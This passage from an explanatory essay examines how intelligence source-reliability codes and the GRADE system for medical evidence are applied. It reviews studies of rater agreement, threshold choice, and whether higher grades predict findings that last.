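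The new measure scales each gap in two ways and keeps the larger result, so a gap near the end of the scale counts for more. The effect disappeared under this measure, and the analysts were most consistent on partly mismatched codes such as A3 and C1 and least consistent on A1 and E5. Among the public, the partly mismatched codes again had the lowest error, and the difference between fully matched and fully mismatched codes was not significant. The partly mismatched codes also did best when the researchers applied the new measure to the 2023 data.

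This does not prove that matched codes are hard to read, because the new measure penalises extreme answers somewhat. The poor result for A1 and E5 could be as artificial as the good result had been. A fairer test compares codes that attract answers in the same part of the scale. In the 2023 data, the matched code C3 had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Even that comparison is not quite fair if those analysts read E1 as Samet's captains did, at about 75%, because E1 was then closer to the end of the scale than C3. Mismatched codes may still be somewhat harder to read, but it would take a larger experiment to tell.

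The 2025 experiments also showed that the wording of the question changes how much weight readers give to the source. The researchers compared three pairs of codes (A5 and E1, A3 and C1, and C5 and E3) in which one code had the better letter and the other the better number. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts rated the code with the better letter higher in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. People seem to associate trust with whoever supplied the information, even when the question is about the information itself. When asked about accuracy, analysts rated E1 above A5, but neither group showed a clear preference in any other pair.

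The later participants favored the number much less strongly than the captains had. The captains were judging a specific event, an attack on a camp, while the later participants saw only a code. The label for a 1 had also changed from "confirmed by other sources" to "completely credible", which may have made it less persuasive. The experiments described so far don't separate these explanations.

In both groups, perceived accuracy predicted how likely people were to use the information, for all four codes the researchers tested. Perceived trustworthiness did so only among the public, and only for E5. An organisation that wants a single rating to guide whether people use a report should therefore ask about accuracy.

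Training made little visible difference to these patterns, although 62% of the analysts knew the scales and only 13% of the public did. Analysts who were inconsistent on one type of code tended to be inconsistent on the others too. This suggests some people read the codes more consistently than others, but the evidence was weaker among the public. Analysts who know the scales may not use them every day, and specialists who handle reports from human sources might do better.

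### Grading finished analysis

Assessors also struggle to agree when they grade a whole analysis. The US standards for analysis, in Directive 203, come with a scale for rating reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on criteria such as use of sources and logic. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, gave a slightly simplified version to 41 postgraduates in London, whose only training was half an hour to read it and ask questions. They assessed 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three people rating each report. The reliability of their ratings was 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

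In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent about 45 minutes practising in small groups, where they had to agree on the marks for a sample report. Reliability rose to 0.61 for the ten reports that three people assessed, but this overstates the benefit of the training. The researchers had chosen the reports that produced the least agreement in the first experiment, and agreement on some of those would have risen the second time by chance alone. The students who assessed a given report had also practised together, so they may have picked up the same habits, which another group would not share. With so few reports, the estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.89.

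Reliability also depended on how the marks were combined. When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, reliability in the first experiment fell from 0.29 to about zero, even though the students' marks on each criterion had not changed. An organisation that reports a single overall grade should therefore publish how it combines the marks and test the reliability of the combined grade.

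The 2019 test with fifteen raters also found poor agreement between individual marks, even after two hours of training. Averages of three raters' marks agreed well, so the researchers advised using at least three raters. Interviews with the raters help explain why training did not help more. Some could not tell where "fair" ended and "good" began. Others complained that the scale rewarded a report for features such as headings that separated evidence from assumptions, even if the content was poor. One pointed out that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, but lose marks for explaining it badly.

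The raters in these experiments were postgraduates or people with research degrees, and the problems contained all the information needed to solve them. Professional assessors have more experience, but real reports are harder to assess, so it is unclear whether professionals would agree with each other any more closely. Averaging several raters' scores should help either way, but it would not correct a flaw in the scale that affects all of them.

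### Do better grades go with true reports?

The field exercise recorded the codes that officers chose, the school compared codes with its own answers, and the later studies examined how people interpreted codes or rated the quality of reasoning. These experiments show that the codes are unreliable in use. None of them followed real graded reports to find out which proved true, so they don't measure how much more likely a B2 report is to be true than a C3 report.

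Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains why it is hard to score officials' judgments of uncertainty in national security. Important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly enough to be scored, and secrecy adds to the difficulty.

These obstacles matter less for spot reports, which are numerous and often concern things that someone can verify within days, such as whether a unit has moved. On average, the captains took "probably true" to mean a 79% chance of being true and "possibly true" to mean 61%. If reports with those grades turned out to be true at those rates, a service would need about 100 reports at each grade, with known outcomes, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In the Army's exercise, A1 and B2 made up 80% of ratings, so at most a fifth of the reports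 could have been graded 3, or "possibly true". At that rate, the service would have to rate and check at least 500 reports to collect 100 with that grade. A large exercise could supply that many, and its organisers would know what the opposing side had done.

### Replacing the code with a probability

Because readers interpret the codes so differently, Samet proposed replacing them with a single number for the probability that the report is true. The officer would base it on all the available information, including the source's record. The service would also keep that record separately to manage its sources, and could use it as the estimate when it had no other information. Of the 37 captains, 21 wanted a single scale and 16 did not. If one were adopted, 18 wanted both words and numbers, 11 wanted numbers alone and 8 wanted words alone.

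Ringel and colleagues had suspected that many officers already formed a rough likelihood and then translated it into one of the six categories. If so, the code discards information that the reader then has to guess. A percentage would keep that information, and a computer could use it directly. It would also mean the same thing in every language, which NATO's own analysts gave as a reason for switching. Most importantly, a service could check its officers' calibration, which it can't do with a rating of 2 because nobody has specified how often information rated 2 should be correct.

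Using probabilities instead of grades would do more to fix how reports are read than how they are graded. A reader could no longer take 70% to mean 40%, but an officer who now writes B2 on three-quarters of his reports might write 80% on them instead. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to give probabilities that matched the outcomes, and recommended training with feedback on their performance. That feedback requires data on which reports were true, which the service has found hard to collect.

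The best reason for keeping the codes is that a single probability doesn't show why a report is doubtful, so an analyst can't tell from it what to do next. The captains gave both A4 and E2 reports a probability of a little over half. An A4 report comes from a trusted source but conflicts with what the service already believes, so an analyst might go back and ask the source how he knows. An E2 report fits the rest of the evidence but comes from a source with a bad record, so the analyst would do better to look for another source.

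Samet regarded F and 6 as an easy way out of a difficult evaluation, and officers may well use them that way. But sometimes there is no basis for a judgement, and an officer who must give a percentage anyway will probably write 50%. The reader could then mistake a report that nobody could check for one with strong evidence on both sides.

Probabilities are also difficult to combine. In the submarine example, two equally good and independent reports raised the chance of a departure from 20% to 67% and then to 94%. If each report had arrived with only the label "67%", an analyst could not have reached 94%, because the label doesn't show that the starting point was 20%. If she multiplied the odds on the two labels, 2 to 1 each, she would get 4 to 1, or 80%. A report that lowered the chance from 90% to 67% would have the same label, although it is evidence that the submarine stayed in port.

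The codes don't give the starting probability either, so this is an argument for reporting more alongside the probability rather than for keeping the codes as they are. An officer could write "67%, up from 20%; usually reliable source, not yet confirmed". This would take longer than writing "B3", and officers in the Army's exercise often did not write even those two characters. A service may be able to expect only a percentage in a spot report sent during a battle. For a report that could change a major decision, the extra words would take little extra effort, and the next analyst could use them to correct the estimate if the source turned out to be lying.

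## How does GRADE rate a body of medical evidence?

Medical reviewers use GRADE to give one rating to a body of evidence, which means all the studies that bear on one outcome of one question. They can grade many studies together because trials produce numbers that can be pooled, whereas an intelligence officer grades reports one at a time. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and the reviewers record their reasons for it.

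GRADE replaced a confusing collection of older scales. *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues) reproduces advice from several medical guidelines, in which a statement on pneumonia is labelled "level II", one on heart failure "C" and one on diabetes "E", and a reader can't tell which has the best support. Many of the older scales ranked evidence by little more than study design, so a careless randomised trial could outrank a careful non-randomised study. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) adds that earlier systems mixed up the quality of the evidence with the strength of the advice, and did not show how raters reached their judgements. An informal group began work on a common system in 2000. More than 120 organisations now endorse or use GRADE, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

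*Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes GRADE's guidance as out of date and poorly organised after 20 years of papers. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, and his colleagues therefore published Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the BMJ that covers only the essentials for comparing one treatment with one alternative.

### From a question to a starting level

Reviewers begin by framing a question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) uses the standard PICO format, which specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, trials can answer "In adults with a new episode of back pain, does paracetamol reduce pain more than placebo does?", whereas "Does paracetamol help with back pain?" is too vague. The outcomes should include harms as well as benefits, and a guideline panel also decides which outcomes are critical to the decision.

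The reviewers then search systematically for relevant studies and pool the results for each outcome. This gives them a point estimate, their best single figure for the effect, and a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies if chance is the only source of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled figure is usually a relative risk. A relative risk of 0.5 means half as many events, but that could be a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. Patients care about the absolute difference, so reviewers calculate it by applying the relative risk to the baseline risk, which patients would face without the treatment.

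Reviewers must also choose the threshold or range that their certainty will refer to. The working group used to sort thresholds by how much context went into choosing them, but these categories confused people, and Hultcrantz and colleagues announced in 2025 that the group would stop using them. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) narrows the choice to two thresholds, which are no effect and the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients would consider important). It leaves out the thresholds for moderate and large effects, which GRADE users had found difficult to apply.

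If the reviewers choose the minimal important difference as their threshold and the point estimate is larger, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. If the point estimate is smaller, they rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, because random allocation leaves only chance differences between the groups. Evidence from observational studies, in which patients and doctors choose the treatment, starts with a low rating. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

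### Five reasons to lower a rating

Risk of bias comes from flaws such as predictable allocation, missing results, or patients who know which treatment they are getting. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to class each study as low or high risk, and then to check how much weight the high-risk studies have in the pooled result. If the high-risk studies dominate, reviewers usually lower the rating by one level. The threshold might be at least 55% of the weight, or more than 65%. If the high-risk studies don't dominate, reviewers compare their results with those of the low-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk ones, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the results had been similar, they could have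 used all the trials without lowering the rating, because a flaw that could bias a result does not always do so.

Review teams disagree about how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws respectively. They consider one or two reasonable, but acknowledge that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

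Inconsistency means that results differ between studies for no known reason. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) compares two invented sets of four trials. In one set, the relative risks range from 0.71 to 0.76. In the other, they are 0.44, 0.45, 1.17 and 1.25, so two trials suggest a large benefit and two suggest harm. The pooled relative risks are almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.74, so looking only at them would hide the conflict. Reviewers therefore check how far apart the individual estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap and which side of the threshold each estimate falls on.

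The I-squared statistic estimates how much of the variation between results is due to something other than chance. For each trial, a statistician squares the distance between its result and the pooled result, then divides by the variance expected from chance. (For relative risks, the distances are on a logarithmic scale.) The sum of these figures is called Q. If only chance were at work, Q would on average be one less than the number of trials. I-squared is the share of Q above that level, or zero if Q is below it:

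I² = (Q − (number of trials − 1)) / Q

In the conflicting set, Q is about 42, so I-squared is (42 − 3) / 42, or 93%. In the other set, I-squared is 0%.

A high I-squared does not always matter. Suppose two very large trials find relative risks of 0.78 and 0.82, each with a margin of error of about 2%. I-squared would be 92%, although few patients would care about the difference. In 13 real trials of local painkilling injections after knee surgery, I-squared was about 95%, but 12 of the trials favoured the injections. Guyatt and colleagues would keep the rating for the claim that the injections reduce pain by any amount, but lower it for the claim that they reduce pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, because eight trials reached that threshold and five did not.

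Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trial that invited people to have a colonoscopy. The invitations reduced colorectal cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. This is direct evidence for a health minister considering a screening programme, but indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, because many of the people invited did not have one. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having the test reduces cancer by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000, but this estimate has a greater risk of bias.

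Indirectness is most worrying when a trial measures a substitute for the outcome that matters. If a trial in people with severe kidney disease measures bone density instead of fractures, its evidence about fractures might lose one level. If it measures only calcium and phosphate metabolism, the evidence would lose two levels, because the link to fractures is weaker.

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. If the confidence interval crosses the threshold, the evidence loses at least one level, and usually two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Even when the interval doesn't cross the threshold, reviewers should be wary of a large effect based on little data, because later studies often fail to repeat such results. Reviewers compare the total number of participants with the optimal information size, the number a single well-planned trial would need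 to detect a modest effect.

For example, take a baseline risk of 10% and a treatment expected to reduce it by a quarter, to 7.5%. Planners usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, which leads to the factor of 7.85 in this formula:

participants per group = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925) / (0.10 − 0.075)²

The required sample is about 2,000 people per group, or 4,000 in total. Suppose small trials with 600 participants between them find that a drug halves the risk, with a confidence interval for the relative risk of 0.27 to 0.91. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, but raters would still lower the evidence rating by a level or two because 600 is far below 4,000.

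Publication bias arises when disappointing studies stay unpublished. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, the agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A search of the journals would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials and only 3 others. Reviewers can rarely check a regulator's files, so they look for warning signs, such as a body of evidence that consists only of small trials funded by manufacturers. With ten or more studies, they can also plot each result against its precision to see whether small, unfavourable studies seem to be missing. Because such a gap can have other causes, Guyatt and colleagues suggest rating publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

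### Reasons to raise a rating

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence that has no other serious flaws. They consider raising it one level when the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such large effects. In one review, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating one level.

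A dose-response pattern, in which larger doses go with larger effects, is another reason to raise a rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common the more coffee people drank. Smoking explained the pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The original system has a third reason to rate evidence up: confounding that would hide the effect. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still live longer than the others. The difference in sickness would make the drug look worse, so it can't explain the benefit. The GRADE Working Group still expects raters to consider this, but Core GRADE omits it.

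### A worked rating

Suppose several randomised trials, with about 2,400 participants in total, test a daily tablet for preventing chest infections in winter. Without the tablet, 100 in 1,000 people get an infection. The relative risk with the tablet is 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.03). That means an estimated 20 fewer infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 38 fewer to 3 more.

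The evidence starts with a high rating. The reviewers want to know whether the tablet prevents any infections, so their threshold is no effect. The interval crosses that threshold, so they lower the rating by at least one level. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, covers a similar case. Two large trials found a relative risk of death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The expert who replied was inclined to lower the rating by two levels, because a 13% increase in deaths would be a substantial harm. The interval for the tablet allows an increase in infections of only 3%, so one level seems enough.

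Suppose also that 70% of the weight comes from trials in which participants knew whether they were taking the tablet. Those taking it may have been less inclined to report a cough. The reviewers therefore lower the rating by a second level, to low. In GRADE's standard wording, they would write that the tablet "may reduce" chest infections. At moderate certainty they would write "likely reduces", and at high certainty they could write "reduces".

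The rating depends on the threshold, as the following table shows.

| Smallest reduction that matters, per 1,000 | Claim that the reviewers rate | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reduction | The tablet reduces infections | Yes | Low |
| 10 | The reduction is important | Yes | Low |
| 30 | The tablet has little or no effect | Yes | Low |
| 40 | The tablet has little or no effect | No | Moderate |

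The certainty is the same with thresholds of 10 and 30, but the conclusion changes from "the tablet may have an important benefit" to "the tablet may have little or no important benefit". With a threshold of 40, the whole interval falls within the range that patients would consider unimportant, so only the risk of bias lowers the rating. Even that deduction is doubtful. The lack of blinding probably made the tablet look better than it is, and Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering a rating when correcting for the likely bias would only strengthen the conclusion. The trials could then provide high-certainty evidence that the tablet's benefit is too small to matter, even though they provide only low-certainty evidence that it works.

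The choice of threshold also affects ratings in real reviews. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating for imprecision if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths, but not if it is 5. A panel that chose its threshold after seeing such results could pick the rating it wanted, so it should set the threshold beforehand, based on what patients value.

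The baseline risk also affects the rating. For people whose risk of a chest infection is 20 in 1,000, the same relative risk means 4 fewer infections per 1,000, with an interval from about 8 fewer to 1 more. If patients care only about reductions of at least 10 per 1,000, the trials provide at least moderate certainty that the tablet has little or no effect on this group.

At the end, reviewers ask whether the rating seems right overall. If they have already lowered it for another reason and "very low" seems too harsh, Clarity Research suggests lowering it only once for imprecision. It also told a reviewer whose procedure had produced too high a rating for one tiny trial that a rating should reflect the raters' own considered judgement. This final check prevents absurd results, but it also lets raters start from a conclusion and choose deductions to fit it. Two teams with different instincts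 could both follow the rules and reach different ratings.

### How reviewers record their reasons

GRADE users record their judgements in an evidence profile, a table with a row for each outcome and notes on each deduction. The row for the tablet might look like this.

| Outcome | Evidence | Risk of bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision | Publication bias | Effect per 1,000 | Certainty |
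|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest infection | Randomised trials, 2,400 people | Serious (a) | Not serious | Not serious | Serious (b) | Undetected | 20 fewer (38 fewer to 3 more) | Low |

(a) Trials without blinding have 70% of the weight, and participants reported their own symptoms.
(b) The interval includes no effect.

The notes let a reader disagree with one judgement without rejecting the whole rating. For example, a reader who learned that X-rays had confirmed every infection might decide that blinding hardly mattered and treat the evidence as moderate. The summary of findings table, a shorter version for general readers, leaves out the columns for the separate judgements.

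The profile has a row for each outcome because the same trials can provide good evidence on one outcome and poor evidence on another. Without blinding, a doctor's expectations might affect whether she diagnoses a stroke, but not whether she records a death. Guyatt and colleagues published a profile for antibiotics in children with ear infections. It shows high certainty that antibiotics leave 72 fewer children per 1,000 in pain after two to seven days, but only moderate certainty about hearing, because the trials tested the children's eardrums rather than their hearing.

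Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash affected 43 more children per 1,000 on antibiotics, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate too. They found this rating the hardest. The rate of side effects varied from 1% to 56% between trials, and most of the cases came from the trial with the highest risk of bias. The reviewers lowered the rating by one level, giving inconsistency as the main reason and describing the risk of bias in a note.

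The same profile, published in 2011, rates the evidence on pain after 24 hours as high, although the relative risk of 0.90 has a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.04. Under the 2025 rules, reviewers asking whether antibiotics relieve pain at all would lower that rating, because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. A high rating from 2011 may therefore not mean the same as one given today.

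### From certainty to advice

Systematic reviewers stop once they have rated each outcome. A guideline panel also sets an overall certainty, which is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, and then decides what to recommend and how strongly. The Irish guidelines often based strong advice on weak evidence, but a panel can also recommend a treatment only weakly when the evidence for it is strong. For example, Schünemann and colleagues describe high-quality evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of people with a certain stage of lung cancer by a few months. A panel might still make a weak recommendation because some patients would not accept the side effects for so little extra time.

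Some advice needs no rating. For example, one guideline recommends that doctors give the carers of people with schizophrenia basic information about the illness. Nobody has tested this against withholding the information, because such a trial would be unacceptable. Rating the evidence "very low" for lack of trials would wrongly suggest that the advice is doubtful.

### Should observational studies start at low?

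Critics call the low starting point for observational studies arbitrary. A study that follows 100,000 patients and adjusts carefully for their age and health starts two levels below a small trial, before anyone has examined how well either was run. This resembles the ranking by study design that GRADE was meant to replace.

Guyatt and colleagues reply that people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that remain even after statistical adjustment. The coffee studies show how convincing the resulting error can look. Reviewers can also raise the starting rating of observational evidence or lower that of trials. Guyatt and colleagues don't start observational evidence at a lower rating where confounding isn't a problem. For example, a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. It had no comparison group, but they treat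 it as high-certainty evidence of harm because perforations hardly ever happen otherwise.

This reply justifies a penalty, but its size should depend on the question. People who take vitamins may also exercise more and smoke less, so confounding is a serious problem for a study linking vitamins to long life. It is a smaller worry when a drug has an unexpected side effect, because doctors could not have considered that effect when choosing who should get the drug.

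The working group later allowed observational evidence to start at high if reviewers assess the studies with ROBINS-I, a tool for judging risk of bias in non-randomised studies. Reviewers list the confounders that matter for their question, then answer detailed questions about seven kinds of bias. Because they judge confounding directly, starting the evidence at low as well would penalise it twice for the same problem. They lower the rating for the confounding they find, often by two levels.

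Guyatt and colleagues expect both methods to produce the same final rating. If they are right, most observational evidence will still be rated low or very low, but reviewers who use ROBINS-I will have to explain which confounders led them to lower the rating. Critics can then challenge that explanation with evidence about the particular study, for example by showing that the researchers measured smoking accurately.

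The disadvantage is that ROBINS-I takes a lot of work. Studies of its first version found that teams often misunderstood its questions, used it incorrectly and needed a lot of time to complete it. Core GRADE therefore keeps the low starting point for observational studies, which is probably safer for a team without the expertise to use the tool well. The extra work makes more sense when trials are impossible and a major decision depends on a few good observational studies.

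## Do GRADE raters agree, and do their grades predict which findings last?

GRADE's designers were the first to test whether they agreed on its ratings. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Briss and colleagues, 2005) describes a pilot in which 17 members of the GRADE working group independently rated the evidence on 12 questions, such as whether to fluoridate drinking water. All 17 had experience with other grading systems and worked from the same 12 evidence profiles. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from about 0 to 0.82 across the questions. It was 0.395 for all 46 outcomes together and 0.270 for the overall rating of each question.

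The kappas for single questions are less informative than they look. On hormone replacement therapy, 11 of 13 judges rated the evidence high for each of seven outcomes, and two rated it moderate. Pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time, but kappa was −0.08 because chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, given the same mix of ratings for every outcome. The kappa for all 46 outcomes is a fairer summary because the quality of the evidence varied much more between them.

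On other questions the judges really did disagree. When they rated the overall evidence comparing newer antidepressants with an older type, two chose high, four moderate, five low and four very low. They disagreed partly about how to rate the evidence on deaths by poisoning. In British statistics, there were 1 per 100,000 people a year on the newer drugs and 58 on the older ones, but the group had not yet agreed on when such a large difference should raise the rating of observational data. After discussion, the judges settled on moderate for the evidence on poisoning deaths, a rating only four of them had chosen before the discussion.

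After discussion, the judges reached consensus on 43 of 48 outcomes, sometimes by changing their rules. For the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, six judges had rated the overall evidence moderate, three low and eight very low. They then agreed that when every outcome favours the same option, the overall rating should follow the stronger evidence. Under the new rule they rated the evidence high, which none of them had done before.

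### Why two later studies seem to conflict

In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues tested GRADE in ordinary use. Two reviewers independently graded the evidence in each of three systematic reviews from their own research centre. The table shows kappa for each set of ratings where it could be calculated. Kappa could not be calculated where one reviewer had given the same answer every time, so the table shows the percentage of ratings on which the two agreed instead.

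| Judgement | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Rotator cuff tears (24 ratings) | Pain after hip fracture (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

A year later, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They had 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. For two raters, using GRADE raised reliability from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With three raters using GRADE, reliability was 0.80 for students and 0.74 for members, and with four it was 0.84 and 0.79.

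Much of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Mustafa and colleagues' figures rise with the number of raters, as the reliability of an average does. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied backwards, implies a reliability of 0.49 to 0.57 for a single rater, which is not far above Hartling and colleagues' best overall kappa of 0.44 for agreement between two reviewers. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, also describe the agreement between individual raters in the Mustafa study as moderate. "Reproducible" therefore applies to the combined judgement of two or more people, and does not mean that a reader can rely on one rater's grade.

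The raters' preparation also differed. Mustafa and colleagues gave everyone two training exercises, whereas Hartling and colleagues' reviewers had read the guidance but had no formal GRADE training. The trained students did about as well as the working group's members, which suggests that newcomers can learn the system quickly. But neither study compared trained raters with untrained ones, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The improvement over first impressions is also hard to interpret, because the raters had already looked at each outcome once before using GRADE.

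The evidence in the Hartling study was probably harder to grade. Some of its comparisons had no pooled result, whereas Mustafa and colleagues used quantitative syntheses. Without a pooled result there is no single confidence interval, so the Hartling reviewers had no obvious way to judge precision. They also had to convert scores from 0 to 9 for non-randomised studies into three levels of risk of bias, and they disagreed about whether "very low" should apply only when there was no evidence at all.

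Meader and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreements by breaking GRADE into specific questions, such as whether the analysis included more than 80% of a trial's participants. Two reviewers answered the questions for each of 29 meta-analyses, usually in about half an hour. They agreed almost perfectly on every question about imprecision, the category with the least agreement in Hartling and colleagues' study. They agreed less often than expected by chance on whether the trials' patients and treatments were applicable to the review question. A checklist can therefore make raters agree on facts, such as whether an interval includes both benefit and harm. It helps much less when they have to decide how different a group of patients must be before the evidence becomes indirect.

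### GRADE against its rivals

Wu, Chung and colleagues developed an alternative to GRADE called CHIMERAS and compared the two in a randomised trial, reported in *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*. They randomly assigned raters to one system, trained them in it and had them grade 100 Cochrane reviews. Reliability between individual raters was 0.38 with GRADE and 0.54 with CHIMERAS. Reliability between pairs of raters, after each pair had agreed on a grade, was 0.52 with GRADE and 0.78 with CHIMERAS.

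The figures for GRADE help explain why Mustafa and colleagues found that reliability did not improve when pairs of raters discussed their ratings and submitted a consensus. If one rater's reliability is 0.38, the formula predicts 0.55 for the average of two, close to the 0.52 that the pairs reached by discussion. Discussion may therefore have much the same effect as averaging. If so, a team short of time could average its ratings instead of meeting, although it would lose the chance to correct factual mistakes.

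CHIMERAS's developers ran the trial, so an independent team should repeat it. Even if the result holds, CHIMERAS may not be the better system. The two systems produced very different grades, so at least one must be giving readers the wrong impression. Raters using GRADE judged the evidence to be low or very low quality in 77% of the reviews and high quality in 11%. Raters using CHIMERAS judged it to be low or very low quality in 10% and high or very high quality in 54%.

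CINeMA (Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis) is a partly automated alternative to GRADE for network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. Reviewers enter the data and some judgements on a website, and software applies the rules. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) had 13 assessors apply both systems to networks from four published analyses. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC, a statistic that is less sensitive than kappa to how common each grade is. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 with GRADE and from 0.02 to 0.73 with CINeMA. CINeMA's highest score was on a network about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and its lowest was on the largest and most complex network, about strokes.

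This weakness is surprising in a system that automates so much. The software applies the same rules every time, but assessors still choose some of its inputs, and in a large network each choice can affect many comparisons. The two systems agreed perfectly on a small network with few indirect comparisons, but their agreement fell to 0.42 on the stroke network. Both were slow, with median times per network ranging from 160 to 481 minutes for GRADE and from 150 to 330 minutes for CINeMA.

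Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, asked the same 13 people about using the two methods. Participants found GRADE slow and open to subjective judgement, but said that working through each step helped them understand the rating and notice their own mistakes. They found CINeMA faster and easier to use, but some had trouble interpreting its results. Only two had used CINeMA before, compared with six who had used GRADE, so unfamiliarity may explain some of this.

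### Do higher grades go with findings that last?

Even if raters disagree somewhat, their grades could help readers predict which findings will last. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) were the first to test this, in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. Since researchers rarely know a treatment's true effect, they examined whether early estimates stayed stable as more trials were added. They divided 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials, into 160 partial versions, such as the first four trials alone. Working in pairs, 13 professional reviewers graded these versions without knowing the final results. Their reliability was 0.56, close to what Mustafa and colleagues' figures imply for one rater.

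Gartlehner and colleagues counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size. They used three definitions of "similar" and compared the results with a survey of 208 experts on how often estimates with each grade should remain stable.

A second test used real updates. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 Cochrane reviews that gained new data between 2016 and 2021. A result counted as stable if the update changed neither its direction nor its statistical significance.

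| Grade | Share that experts expected to last | Share of early estimates that lasted (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Share that survived an update (Djulbegovic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least 86% | 71–76% | 93% |
| Moderate | Between 60% and 86% | Within the expected range | 76% |
| Low | Between 33% and 60% | More than expected | 65% |
| Very low | At most 33% | 54% or more | 75% |

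In the first test, the grades barely separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The C index is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a better grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative grades would score 0.5, and GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58. A perfect score of 1 was unrealistic because the experts expected some high-graded estimates to change and some low-graded ones to last. If every grade had performed in the middle of its expected range, the C index would have been about 0.75.

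The apparent failure of the high grades is less certain than the rest of this result. Reviewers gave only 17 of the 160 versions a high grade, and 12 of those lasted by the strictest definition. With so few cases, the true share that lasts could plausibly be from 47% to 87%, which just includes the 86% the experts expected.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* concludes that many of the low grades were too strict, but the study's design probably exaggerates how strict they were. Every partial version came from a body of evidence that ended up with a high grade, so the test excluded questions on which the evidence stayed poor or contradictory. The final estimate also included the early trials, which brought it closer to the early estimate. Because all the evidence came from randomised trials, the test could not show whether observational studies should start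 two levels lower, as they do in GRADE.

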